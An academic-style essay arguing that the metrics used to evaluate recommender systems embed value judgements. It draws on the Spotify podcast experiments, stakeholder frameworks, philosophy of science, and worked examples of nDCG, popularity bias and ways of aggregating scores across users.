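# Do the Metrics Used to Evaluate Recommender Systems Encode Values, and How Can Those Values Be Made Explicit?

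## How recommender systems are judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. Online shops use one to suggest products, job sites to suggest vacancies, and social networks to decide which posts come first. A music streaming service has a catalogue far larger than anyone could browse, so when a listener opens the app, the recommender system picks a few songs, playlists or podcasts and ranks them. Its makers judge how well it does this by measuring how often its predictions were right, how long people listened, and how many subscribers stayed.

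*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) gives the usual formal description, in which a function assigns a number to every pair of user and item, and each user sees the items with the highest numbers. In GroupLens, an influential news recommender of 1994, the number was a prediction of the rating a reader would give an article, based on the ratings of like-minded readers. People seldom rate things, so later systems have relied more on *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. The formal description leaves open what the number should represent. It could be the user's enjoyment, and Castells and Jannach point out that it could also include the profit of the business that runs the system.

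### Ranking objectives and evaluation metrics

A recommender system's *ranking objective* is the score it uses to order items when it runs. An *evaluation metric* is a number people use to judge whether one recommender system is better than another. The two are easy to confuse because both may involve the same data, such as clicks and minutes spent.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify ordered a shelf of podcast suggestions on its home page. For each listener and show, the system multiplied two predictions: the chance that the listener would try the show on seeing it, and the number of days, out of the next 60, on which someone who had tried it would play it. This product was the ranking objective, so the shows with the highest product came first. An older version had used only the first prediction, so a show that many people tried once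 and dropped could outrank one with fewer but more loyal listeners.

The team judged the system by several metrics, including the number of new shows people discovered per suggestion seen and the minutes they spent on those shows over the next 60 days. They then tested a faster way to estimate how loyal a new show's listeners would be. Minutes per suggestion rose by more than 10%, while discoveries per suggestion fell slightly. Both versions of the system ranked shows by the same formula. Someone still had to decide which result mattered more, and Spotify later adopted the new method.

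Castells and Jannach note that some algorithms directly optimise the final metric, or an approximation that is easier to compute. But an outsider can judge a system by a standard its makers never used. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, observe that an auditor may measure how a system serves different groups without feeding the results back into the ranking.

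### Three ways of testing

An *offline test* uses behaviour that a service has already recorded, such as a log of what listeners played. The researcher hides part of the log, trains the system on the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. The test is cheap to run, and other researchers can repeat it on the same data. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, call it the dominant method in academic research and cite a count that found it in more than 70% of published studies. The share is higher in some parts of the field. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of one specialised type of system, found offline tests in 88% of studies, user studies in 8%, and a live experiment in a single paper.

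A log records only what happened. If a listener never played a song because she had never heard of it, recommending it counts as a mistake in the test, though she might have loved it. Zangerle and Bauer (2022), in *Evaluating Recommender Systems*, list this among several reasons to doubt that offline results carry over to real use. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked a set of models using ordinary, sparse logs, then ranked them again using denser data, in which people had given feedback on far more of the items. How closely the rankings agreed depended on the dataset and on which dense feedback the researchers treated as the truth, and no offline test design was best in every case.

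In an *A/B test*, the company randomly assigns users of the live service to one of two versions and compares what they do. In May 2026, the streaming platform NetEase Cloud Music spent two weeks testing an additional method of finding candidates to recommend. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports that listening time per session rose by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts, and that the share of displayed playlists that users added to their favourites rose by 3.0%. Effects this small are hard to detect without many users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports that such tests require millions of users, take weeks, and may give some people a worse service in the meantime. According to the paper, the usual compromise is to reject weak versions in offline tests and run live tests only on the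 few that remain.

Many researchers regard A/B tests as the most realistic kind of test because they capture real choices in real circumstances. However, few people outside the companies can run one, and the result is usually a record of behaviour from which evaluators must infer what users wanted. Economists call a preference inferred in this way a *revealed preference*. The inference can be wrong. Zangerle and Bauer describe a listener who closes a music app in the middle of a song. The system may treat this as a sign of dislike, but the listener may simply have arrived at work.

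Researchers can instead ask people what they want, which is called their *stated preference*. In a user study, a small group tries the system and answers questions about, for example, satisfaction, trust or whether the suggestions felt new. These answers can cover things that logs don't record, but the samples are small and people tend to behave differently when they know they are being studied. Large services can also question users during live tests. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform that tracked viewing time, likes and follows, and, as separate metrics, satisfied and dissatisfied answers to a questionnaire. Both the behaviour and the answers improved, but the team had trained the system on questionnaire answers, and the two might not improve together without such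 training.

### The main families of metric

Every test has to produce a number, and most of the metrics in use belong to one of five families.

- Accuracy metrics measure how well a system's predictions match what people actually rated, played or bought.
- Engagement metrics measure how much people click, play, like, share or watch.
- Business metrics measure what the operator gains, such as sales, revenue or subscribers who stay.
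- Diversity metrics measure how much the items differ from one another, either within one person's recommendations or listening, or across many people's.
- Fairness metrics measure whether a system serves different groups of people equally well, or gives comparable items comparable *exposure*, meaning the share of attention they can expect from their positions in the rankings.

The families of metrics overlap. A subscriber to a music service pays the same fee however much she listens, so her listening time earns the company nothing directly. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) explains that companies with this business model often still want more engagement because they treat it as a proxy for retention. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Some proxies are poor. In Bauer, Said and Zangerle's seminar report, *Evaluation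 Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bart Goethals, a researcher who also works in the industry, warns that click-through rate (the share of displayed suggestions that people click) often reflects only short-term behaviour and may diverge from the revenue the operator wants. In the same report, Jürgen Ziegler recalls an old finding that accuracy may correlate only weakly with how good users think the recommendations are.

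Zangerle and Bauer advise against judging a system by one metric, since improving that metric may worsen something nobody measured. That seems right, but a team using five metrics still has to decide which five to use and what to do when they conflict.

### Whose interests count

Researchers mostly judge a recommender system from the perspective of the person who receives the recommendations. Burke and colleagues consider six types of *stakeholder*, meaning any person or organization that the recommendations affect, including people who never see them.

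| Type | Who they are | Example in music | What they may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | The person who receives recommendations | A listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, wider musical knowledge |
| Provider | The person or organisation whose items the system recommends | The artist who performs a track | Income, a larger audience |
| Upstream | Someone behind the provider who does not supply the item directly | A songwriter who earns royalties from the track | Royalties, recognition |
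| Downstream | Someone whom the consumer's choices affect | The owner of a concert venue | Ticket sales |
| System | The organisation that runs the platform | The streaming service | Revenue, loyal customers |
| Third party | An outsider with an interest in how the system operates | A public authority that enforces transparency rules | Compliance with the law |

Burke and colleagues illustrate third parties with job recommendation, where government agencies try to prevent discrimination in hiring. The nearest equivalent in music is probably a regulator enforcing a law like the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to tell users the main criteria behind their recommendations. The boundaries between the types are loose. Burke and colleagues treat musicians as providers in one example, but in another they place musicians upstream with the songwriters and treat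 the record label as the provider.

These groups can want incompatible things. A service might earn more by favouring songs that are already popular, but this would make it harder for little-known artists to find listeners. Measuring only listening time would not reveal that harm.

### From a value to a metric

Server logs don't directly measure fairness or enjoyment. Burke and colleagues describe the steps people take to turn an ideal into a number, and work through a hypothetical case in which a musician wonders whether a streaming service is doing her any good.

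Burke and colleagues start with a *value*, which they define as a standard that helps a person choose and assess actions. The musician values both connecting with a community of listeners and being paid. A *goal* is more specific and belongs to a particular setting. Her goal is for the service to help her build an audience. The *construct* is the abstract quality to be measured, in this case her audience. *Operationalisation* turns the construct into something one can count. Burke and colleagues define the audience as all users who played her tracks more than a certain number of times within a standard period, perhaps a month.

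It may take a long time to see whether an audience is growing, so as a short-term proxy they use the number of people outside the audience who were recommended one of her songs and then listened to all of it. The *metric* is that number divided by the size of her existing audience.

The metric is sensible, but it depends on several choices, such as counting over a month and treating a song played to the end as a sign that someone liked it, when the phone may just have been in a pocket. The most important choice is to divide the number of new listeners by the number of regular listeners. Suppose the service introduces 50 new people to each of two artists, one with 100 regular listeners and the other with 10,000. The first artist scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.005, whereas without the division they would tie. Burke and colleagues divide because artists' followings differ so much in size,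 and they say that a low score need not trouble a superstar. This is a reasonable view about whom the service ought to help, but someone who saw only the final scores would not know that anybody had taken it.

They recommend making such decisions together with the people affected, using a staged method. Ordinary practice is often much less deliberate. In the seminar report by Bauer and colleagues, Neil Hurley complains that the choice of metrics in published research "can seem arbitrary" and that researchers do not explain why they chose their methods. Zangerle and Bauer relay a similar criticism, that many studies assume more diversity is better without citing any support. Such studies choose the metric first and leave unstated any value it was meant to reflect.

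### One experiment, two winners

In the spring of 2019, Spotify ran an experiment on 852,937 paying users who had never streamed a podcast there. Each saw ten suggestions under the heading "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a model chose podcasts for each person, based largely on the music they listened to. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age bracket, gender and country. Both sets of suggestions were meant to get people to listen to more podcasts.

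Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report that people with the personalised shelf streamed 28.90% more podcasts on average. They also report that, among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories in each person's listening was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. These two sets of listeners are not strictly comparable, because the personalised shelf drew in people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. But variety also fell in a separate analysis restricted to people who would have listened under either system.

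The personalised system produced more streams, but each person heard less variety than with the popularity list, so which system did better depends on the metric. Measuring "diversity" in general would not settle the question, because listeners in the personalised group also differed more from one another than listeners in the other group did. Two people could accept every figure in the study and still disagree about which system was better, because one cares more about how much people listen and the other about how widely. If Spotify had counted only streams, the personalised system would have looked clearly better and this disagreement would not have come up.

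Do the metrics used to evaluate recommender systems contain judgements about what is good and whose interests count? If so, how can those judgements be made explicit?

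## The argument that choosing a metric is choosing a value

Several researchers think that metrics do contain such judgements. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, complain that much of their field treats recommendation as a contest to raise standard scores on standard datasets. They want researchers to say which human or social goals a system serves, and to ask for whom, and in what context, it counts as good. The reasoning behind such views runs roughly as follows:

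1. A recommendation can only be good for some purpose and for somebody.
2. People who use a metric to decide which of two systems is better thereby settle, for that decision, which purpose and whose benefit count.
3. They could have used other metrics, which would have settled these things differently.
4. Their choice of metric is therefore a judgement about what matters.

The first premise is hard to deny. A playlist that helps one listener fall asleep is useless to another who is running, and a song that both enjoy may earn its writer almost nothing. Even defining a good recommendation as one the listener likes specifies a purpose (pleasing people) and a beneficiary (the listener).

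The second premise needs qualifying. A researcher can count streams without believing that more streams are better, just as a doctor can count a patient's cigarettes. People make a value judgment when they use the count to decide which system is better. Even then, the metric may not show what purpose they had in mind. Two managers who judge a music service's recommender systems by listening time will pick the same one, even if one uses that metric because she thinks people listen to what they enjoy and the other because heavy listeners seldom cancel.

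The third premise holds in Spotify's podcast experiment, where one system did better on streams and another on variety. It fails when the same system scores best on every plausible metric, because the choice of metric then doesn't affect which system is chosen. The conclusion is ambiguous because "carrying a value" can mean more than one thing. A team may adopt a metric without judging anything, perhaps because the previous team used it, and whether that metric carries a value depends on which meaning is intended.

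### Three ways of carrying a value

A metric carries a value *by intention* if somebody chose it to serve that value. For example, a streaming service might start measuring the share of plays that go to local musicians because its managers want to support them. The formula doesn't show this intention, so the evidence has to come from people, through interviews, design documents or meeting minutes. However, the reasons people give may be excuses they thought of afterwards.

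A metric carries a value *by assumption* if its formula is a sensible measure of quality only given some judgement about what is good. For instance, the musician's metric that Burke and colleagues describe is a sensible measure of how well a service treats artists only if a new listener matters more to an artist with a small audience than to a star. This is true whatever its inventors intended. An analyst can test for such assumptions by applying the formula to invented cases and asking why one scores higher than another.

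A metric carries a value *by effect* if using it promotes or damages something people care about. Testing this requires observing the metric's effects, ideally in an experiment that compares systems optimized for different metrics. The podcast experiment gives only indirect evidence because it compared two ways of choosing podcasts, not two metrics.

Ward distinguishes four senses of "value-laden" in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, and two of them correspond to intention and effect. Ward thinks many disputes about values in science are spurious because the two sides have different senses in mind.

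A choice of metric can favour one group over another even if nobody intended it to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses software that American healthcare organisations use to find patients who would benefit from extra help with complex illnesses. Its designers wanted to measure patients' need for care and used the cost of their care as a proxy. But Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, partly because access to care was unequal. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients the software picked were Black.

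Ward considers an extreme case in which scientists choose between acceptable options by tossing a coin. If a team chose streams over variety this way, no value need have led them to choose streams, although one may have led them to toss the coin. The effect on listeners would be the same as if the team had chosen deliberately, and the team would have no justification to offer. More commonly, teams avoid deciding by copying the metric from the last paper, with much the same result. The claim that choosing a metric is choosing a value is therefore often false as a description of what people were thinking. It is more secure as a claim about what their choice does and what they would have to defend if challenged.

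### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question in science. According to the *value-free ideal*, moral, social and political values may influence which questions scientists study, but not how they weigh evidence or which conclusions they accept. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* connects this ideal with the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to keep science away from the cultural conflicts of the time. They separated how an idea is discovered from how it is justified, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justifying it.

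Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He first set aside some popular arguments that he found weak, including the argument that scientists make a value judgement whenever they choose a problem to work on. Defenders of the ideal could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. They could say the same about choosing a metric, which looks a lot like choosing a problem.

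Rudner's own argument concerns a later step. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians face the same decision when they choose a significance level, which sets how great a risk of error they will tolerate.

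The argument applies to A/B tests. Suppose a new way of ranking vacancies on a job site seems to increase applications, but the gain might be due to chance. Weak evidence may be enough if a mistaken launch would only waste some engineers' time, but the company should require stronger evidence if it might also hide good jobs from people who need them. However, this shows only that deciding how sure to be before launching involves a value judgement. The company would have to make that judgement even if everyone agreed that the number of applications was the right metric, so the argument can't show that choosing the metric was also a value judgement.

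Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve one of them badly. Given its probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

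Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding when the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

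For recommender systems, Jeffrey's advice would be to publish the results on several metrics and let readers decide. Holtz and colleagues did roughly this when they reported both the rise in podcast streams and the fall in variety. This works well for a research paper, but a company still has to choose which shelf to show, and whoever makes that choice makes the value judgement. More fundamentally, Jeffrey's scientist assigns a probability to a hypothesis whose meaning is already clear, such as that a vaccine contains active virus, whereas no one can assign a probability to "this system gives better recommendations" until someone has said what "better" means.

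### Claims that mix fact and value

Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls hypotheses of this kind *mixed claims*, meaning claims about causes or statistical relations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice can change the result. Alexandrova cites research by Kahneman and Deaton in which higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on the measure.

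By this definition, "the personalised shelf increased podcast streams" is an ordinary empirical claim, while "the personalised shelf gave people better recommendations" is a mixed claim. Researchers who infer the second from the first make a value judgement. Alexandrova would say this is true even if they are only following the custom of their field, because they are adopting a judgement its founders made.

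Researchers can avoid endorsing that judgement by stating the result conditionally: if better recommendations are the ones people stream more, then the personalised shelf gave better recommendations. Alexandrova, who traces this strategy to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, objects that researchers still have to choose which condition to study. Value judgements also keep coming up in the details, as when a psychologist who wants to count "healthy" parental involvement has to decide what is healthy. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers that researchers might pick a definition only because nobody has explored it yet. Peters adds that a conditional claim keeps the definition in view, so readers are less likely to mistake a finding about life satisfaction for one about well-being in general.

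Peters seems right about published research, because researchers can report which system wins on each definition of a good recommendation without endorsing any of them. But a company has to act on some definition when it runs its service. If it chooses a shelf because people stream more from it, it is using streaming to define a good recommendation, and that choice affects what its listeners are shown.

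Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about measurement from disagreements about values. Suppose two engineers agree that a music service should help people enjoy themselves, but one thinks finishing a song is the best sign of enjoyment and the other thinks saving it to a playlist is. They disagree mainly about measurement, and validity tests could help them. If one wants people to enjoy themselves and the other wants them to discover unfamiliar music, they disagree about values, and more data won't settle it. Jacobs and Wallach worry that people often treat disputes about values as disputes about measurement, and conduct them in mathematics that those most affected may be unable to follow. They also warn that values play some part in disputes about measurement.

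Choosing a metric because of one's values doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Someone who cares about variety may choose to measure it, but her wish for it to rise is no reason to report that it did. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* attributes a similar limit to Douglas, who lets values act as reasons in their own right in the outer phases of research, but not when scientists interpret evidence or accept theories. Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, thinks that some versions of the value-free ideal may survive the criticisms, though the ideal is probably not the most fruitful guide to future debate. For recommender systems, the version worth keeping allows values to influence the choice of metric but not the score reported.

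### The case for letting behaviour decide

A sceptic might accept all this about well-being but deny that it applies to recommender systems. She might argue that most of their metrics only test whether a system correctly predicted what people would do, and that whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values.

She could add that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want. People have to give up an evening to watch a film, but they can easily tell a researcher they like documentaries, which may sound impressive. Companies seem to have reached a similar view. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that the industry has widely abandoned systems based on people's ratings because they predicted behaviour less well.

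Her last argument is about who has the power to decide what is good for a listener. She thinks the listener is a better candidate than a company's engineers. A platform that overrides people's choices for the sake of their well-being imposes its own idea of a good life on millions of adults. Alexandrova takes this danger seriously too. When eminent economists propose to measure a nation's well-being only by the balance of its people's emotions, citizens who also care about kindness or justice can reasonably object. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give a harder case in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. If a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that diet videos would harm her, may it refuse to show them when she asks? Even people who would say yes might not want to give a company a general licence to act this way.

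The first argument is correct only about prediction. Whether a system predicted someone's next click is a matter of fact, but it doesn't follow that a system with better predictions gives better recommendations. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the usual accuracy metrics treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. That assumption needs its own justification. Said and colleagues point out that a system trained to predict the next click learns to repeat what people did before, when they might have wanted help finding something better.

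The evidence about ratings is partly circular. The companies tested whether ratings or past behaviour better predicted future behaviour. Past behaviour has an obvious advantage in that test, and a better prediction of what people will do doesn't show that it is the better guide to what they want.

The argument about power is the strongest of the three, but it supports the claim that metrics carry values. Respect for people's choices is a value, and someone who adopts an engagement metric for this reason has chosen it to serve that value. The metric may be a good choice, but people choose from a list that the system has already produced, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns that recommendations can alter the preferences that later behaviour reveals. The company also cannot learn from a listener's choices how it should treat the artists she never hears.

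### Revealed preference as a theory of welfare

Someone can use revealed preference to predict behaviour without any view about what is good for people. A shopkeeper who sees that a customer buys coffee every morning can predict that she will buy it tomorrow. But treating behaviour as a measure of how well a system serves people also assumes that people's choices show what they prefer, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. The first assumption is about psychology, and experiments that compare behaviour with stated wishes can test it. The second is a theory of welfare, or what makes a life go well. It competes with theories that identify well-being with pleasant emotions, satisfaction or flourishing, and click data can't show which of these theories is right.

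People who use this theory every day may stop noticing that it is a theory. Alexandrova calls this danger inattention, and says economists have treated the satisfaction of preferences, as revealed by what people will pay, as the definition of well-being. A British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Even the psychological claim is open to doubt. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In the model, someone can spend a long session on a platform and get very little out of it, and a series of changes can keep raising engagement until users suddenly quit. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy, so a platform can't tell from engagement alone whether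 users are better off. Besbes (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, also uses a model to argue that optimising for engagement can greatly reduce users' welfare. Besbes is fairly optimistic about a remedy, because a system that shows several items at once can include some risky ones that a few people will love without losing much engagement. These theoretical results show how engagement and welfare could diverge, but not how often they do.

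Defenders of revealed preference can reply that evaluators should track behaviour for longer. People who feel that a service wastes their evenings may eventually leave it, so retention could reflect regret that clicks don't. Spotify's 60-day measure of podcast listening is a step towards this. But people may also stay out of habit or because their friends are there. And evaluators who prefer 60 days of behaviour to one evening's are still deciding which of a person's choices deserve more trust.

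Alexandrova notes that some economists look for "clean" preferences, the ones that deserve authority, and set the rest aside. This is sensible, since few people would want a system to learn from what they clicked on by accident or while drunk. But someone has to decide which preferences are clean, because we can't determine that from behaviour.

A more modest reply, which doesn't rely on the theory of welfare, is that a company has no business overruling people's choices, even if those choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. This reply seems the best, because evidence that people often choose badly doesn't refute it. It rests on autonomy, which Stray and colleagues list with beneficence and justice as principles that people often treat as basic in medical ethics. Yet autonomy doesn't clearly favour engagement metrics. If someone asks a platform for fewer diet videos and then watches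 one when it appears, both the request and the viewing are choices, but a metric that counts only views leaves out the request.

### Whether the argument is trivial

A reader could also accept the whole argument and ask why it matters, since every measurement reflects somebody's interests. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring a person's height requires decisions, such as whether to include hair and shoes, and whether standing height is relevant for someone who uses a wheelchair. Ward similarly argues that studying the virus that causes COVID-19 and counting the ants in Ward's backyard would both produce knowledge, but only the first is worth public money. If metrics carried values only in the sense that somebody thought them worth calculating, the claim that they carry values would be true but uninteresting.

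Choosing a recommender metric usually involves more of a value judgment than choosing how to measure height. Teams run A/B tests to find out which system is better, and "better" expresses approval in a way that "taller" doesn't. Reasonable measures of height also tend to give the same ranking, whereas streams and variety gave different rankings of the podcast shelves. And measuring a child doesn't make her grow, but a team that judges its work by listening time will keep the changes that increase it, which changes what its users hear. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites work by Wagner and colleagues, who argue that algorithmic systems reshape what they are supposed to measure.

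These are differences of degree. A designer who builds desks to suit people's standing height has also decided who will be comfortable, while some choices between recommender metrics are trivial. Alexandrova suggests a test for well-being research that also suits recommender metrics. Researchers should state the value judgements behind a measure, then check whether the finding survives under other value judgements that people hold. Choosing between two accuracy scores needs no moral argument if both put every candidate system in the same order. If the order changes, whoever picked the metric should explain the choice, and Alexandrova would give the people affected a say in it.

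## What accuracy scores and averages assume about users

Whoever writes the formula for an accuracy metric has to decide what counts as a correct prediction, how much credit it earns, and how to combine the scores of different people. These decisions can involve value judgements, but they are easy to overlook because accuracy metrics seem only to measure how well a system predicted what people did, and the result is a single number.

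### Precision, recall and nDCG

Suppose a researcher tests a recommender system offline by hiding five of the songs one listener played and having the system recommend ten songs. A song counts as *relevant* if it is one of the hidden five. The system recommends three of these, at positions 1, 2 and 10.

*Precision* is the share of recommended items that are relevant, here 3 out of 10, or 0.3. *Recall* is the share of relevant items that the system recommended, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Neither score would change if the three relevant songs had been at positions 8, 9 and 10.

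*nDCG*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on the order. Each item has a gain, which in the simplest version is 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The researcher divides the gain by a number that grows with the item's position:

credit = gain / log₂(position + 1)

A relevant item therefore adds 1 to the score at position 1, 0.63 at position 2 and 0.29 at position 10. The listener's three songs add up to 1.92, which is the DCG. The best possible list would have had all five hidden songs at the top, for a DCG of 2.95. Dividing 1.92 by 2.95 gives an nDCG of 0.65. If the three songs had been at positions 8, 9 and 10, the nDCG would have been only 0.31.

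The researcher repeats the calculation for every listener in the data and takes the average.

### What the formulas take for granted

Anyone who reads these scores as measures of quality assumes that the listener wanted the songs she played, even one she left on while cooking, and didn't want the other seven recommendations, which she may never have heard.

Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, worked out what else has to be true for DCG to match the result of a live test. They proved that, with a suitable estimate of how often people look at each position, DCG gives an unbiased estimate of the clicks, likes or other rewards a new system would earn, provided that five assumptions hold:

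- What a person does in one session doesn't depend on what the system showed in other sessions.
- The chance that she sees an item depends only on its position.
- Her response to an item doesn't depend on the other items in the list.
- The chance that she responds to an item is the chance that she sees it multiplied by the item's quality for her.
- The old system, which produced the log, gave people some chance of seeing every item that the new system would show.

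These assumptions are claims about how users behave, and Jeunen and colleagues expected all of them to fail to some degree on the platform they studied. Some also affect what a team will count as good. The third assumption means that ten nearly identical ballads score as high as ten varied songs, as long as each is relevant. The first means that a listener never tires of a style and her taste never develops. A team that chooses systems by DCG leaves variety and the growth of taste out of its idea of a good service, whether or not anyone on the team thinks they are unimportant.

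The usual logarithm adds the assumption that 63% of people look at the second item and 29% at the tenth. Jeunen and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold in real applications. The choice of discount can change which system scores higher. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) compared an older and a newer film recommendation algorithm on 1,500 users, using a metric in which credit shrinks at each position by a constant factor they call patience. With patience at 0.8, the tenth item earns about 13% as much as the first. With patience at 0.5, it earns about 0.2%. The newer algorithm scored higher than the older one at 0.8 (0.061 to 0.057, a gap that could be due to chance) and lower at 0.5 (0.045 to 0.052). The order reversed at about 0.72.

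A platform can measure how far down a list people look. But people differ, and a researcher who has to pick one number for everybody is also choosing whether the system should suit patient users or hurried ones.

Some metrics use star ratings instead of plays. One of these, *root mean square error*, is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. It treats predicting four stars for a film that a viewer gave five as the same size of error as predicting one star for a film she gave two. This makes sense only if the step from one star to two means as much to her as the step from four to five. Said and colleagues recall that Xavier Amatriain, a recommender systems researcher, objected to this in 2011. Ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they show which of two films a viewer liked more but not by how much. She may use one and two stars almost interchangeably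 for films she disliked, and save five for the handful she loves.

Researchers now mostly use precision, recall and nDCG, but they still have to convert star ratings into gains. For their tests on ratings data, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, followed earlier work in counting only films with four or five stars as relevant. This avoids having to decide how far apart the ratings are, but it treats a film the viewer thought was all right as no more relevant than one she hated.

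Researchers can also give items different gains according to how many people they would satisfy. Diaz and colleagues object that this favours the majority. They imagine a listener who has saved both Black Sabbath and Bach and needs music to study to. Some people with this history would want metal and others classical music. If most would want classical music, it gets the higher gain, and the "ideal" list ranks all of it above any metal. A system that mixed the two would score lower, although it might suit the people who wanted metal much better and the others nearly as well. Here the definition of a perfect score favours the majority, so even a system that achieved one would put the minority second.

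### Why popular items score well

People can only play songs they have come across, and they are more likely to have come across popular ones. Suppose a listener would love ten songs in the catalogue. Two are hits she has heard many times, and eight are obscure songs she has never heard. Her log contains only the hits, which the researcher hides for the test.

Suppose the test data records only two songs that a listener likes, both of them hits. One system recommends the ten most popular songs to everybody. It puts her two hits at positions 1 and 2 and gets an nDCG of 1.00, although she dislikes the other eight songs. A second system recommends ten songs she would love, ranked by how much she would like them. If she would like the eight obscure songs slightly more than the two hits, the hits come at positions 9 and 10, and the system gets an nDCG of 0.36.

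Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, studied the problem of missing data by simulation, where the researcher knows what every simulated user really likes. In some cases the missing data made a popularity-based recommender appear to beat a perfect personalised one. They conclude that researchers will struggle to recognise a large improvement in quality with existing offline methods, because the most novel good recommendations are missing from the log.

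Researchers can correct for part of this. If only one in ten people saw a song, researchers can count each play ten times. The correction relies on the last of the five assumptions above, because a song nobody saw has no plays to multiply, even if people would have loved it. Said and colleagues regard this lack of data on unseen items as the core problem with testing on past data. They think asking users or experts about items missing from the log would help, but doubt that this is practical on a large scale.

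This is a measurement error that can happen even if nobody thinks popular songs are better, and the researchers who make it would presumably like to fix it. However, it harms some people more than others. A team that picks its systems this way will tend to pick ones that serve people with common tastes. Listeners whose favourites are obscure will get worse recommendations than they could have had, and the artists who made those songs will lose listeners.

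### Averaging over listeners

Even if each listener's score were a perfect measure, evaluators would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a music service has ten listeners, of whom eight like mainstream pop and two like folk. System A scores 0.90 for each pop listener and 0.20 for each folk listener. System B scores 0.75 and 0.70, respectively.

| How the evaluator combines the scores | System A | System B | Winner |
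|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten listeners | 0.76 | 0.74 | A |
| Median listener | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| Mean of the two groups' means | 0.55 | 0.725 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.74 | B |
| Worst-served listener | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so low scores pull it down sharply. Search engine researchers have used it to give more weight to searches that go badly.

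Replacing B with A would give each pop listener an extra 0.15, or 1.2 in total, and take 0.50 from each folk listener, or 1.0 in total, so A has the higher mean. The result also depends on who uses the service. If three of the ten listeners liked folk, B would have the higher mean, by 0.735 to 0.69, although both systems would serve pop and folk listeners exactly as before.

*The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance* reports a similar result with real data. Several recommendation methods raised their overall accuracy by doing better for the dominant demographic groups but not for anyone else. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, also found that accuracy differed between demographic groups in two datasets, but the differences only sometimes matched the groups' sizes, so minorities didn't always get the least accurate recommendations.

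The evaluator also makes a choice about people when dividing each listener's DCG by the best score possible for that listener. Jeunen and colleagues proved that this step can reverse which system wins. In a version of their example, a service can recommend to both of its listeners either a ballad, worth 1 to each, or a jazz track, worth nothing to the first and 2.5 to the second. The jazz track wins on average DCG, 1.25 to 1.00. After each score is divided by the listener's best possible score, the ballad wins, because its results become 1 and 0.4, which average 0.70, while the jazz track's become 0 and 1, which average 0.50.

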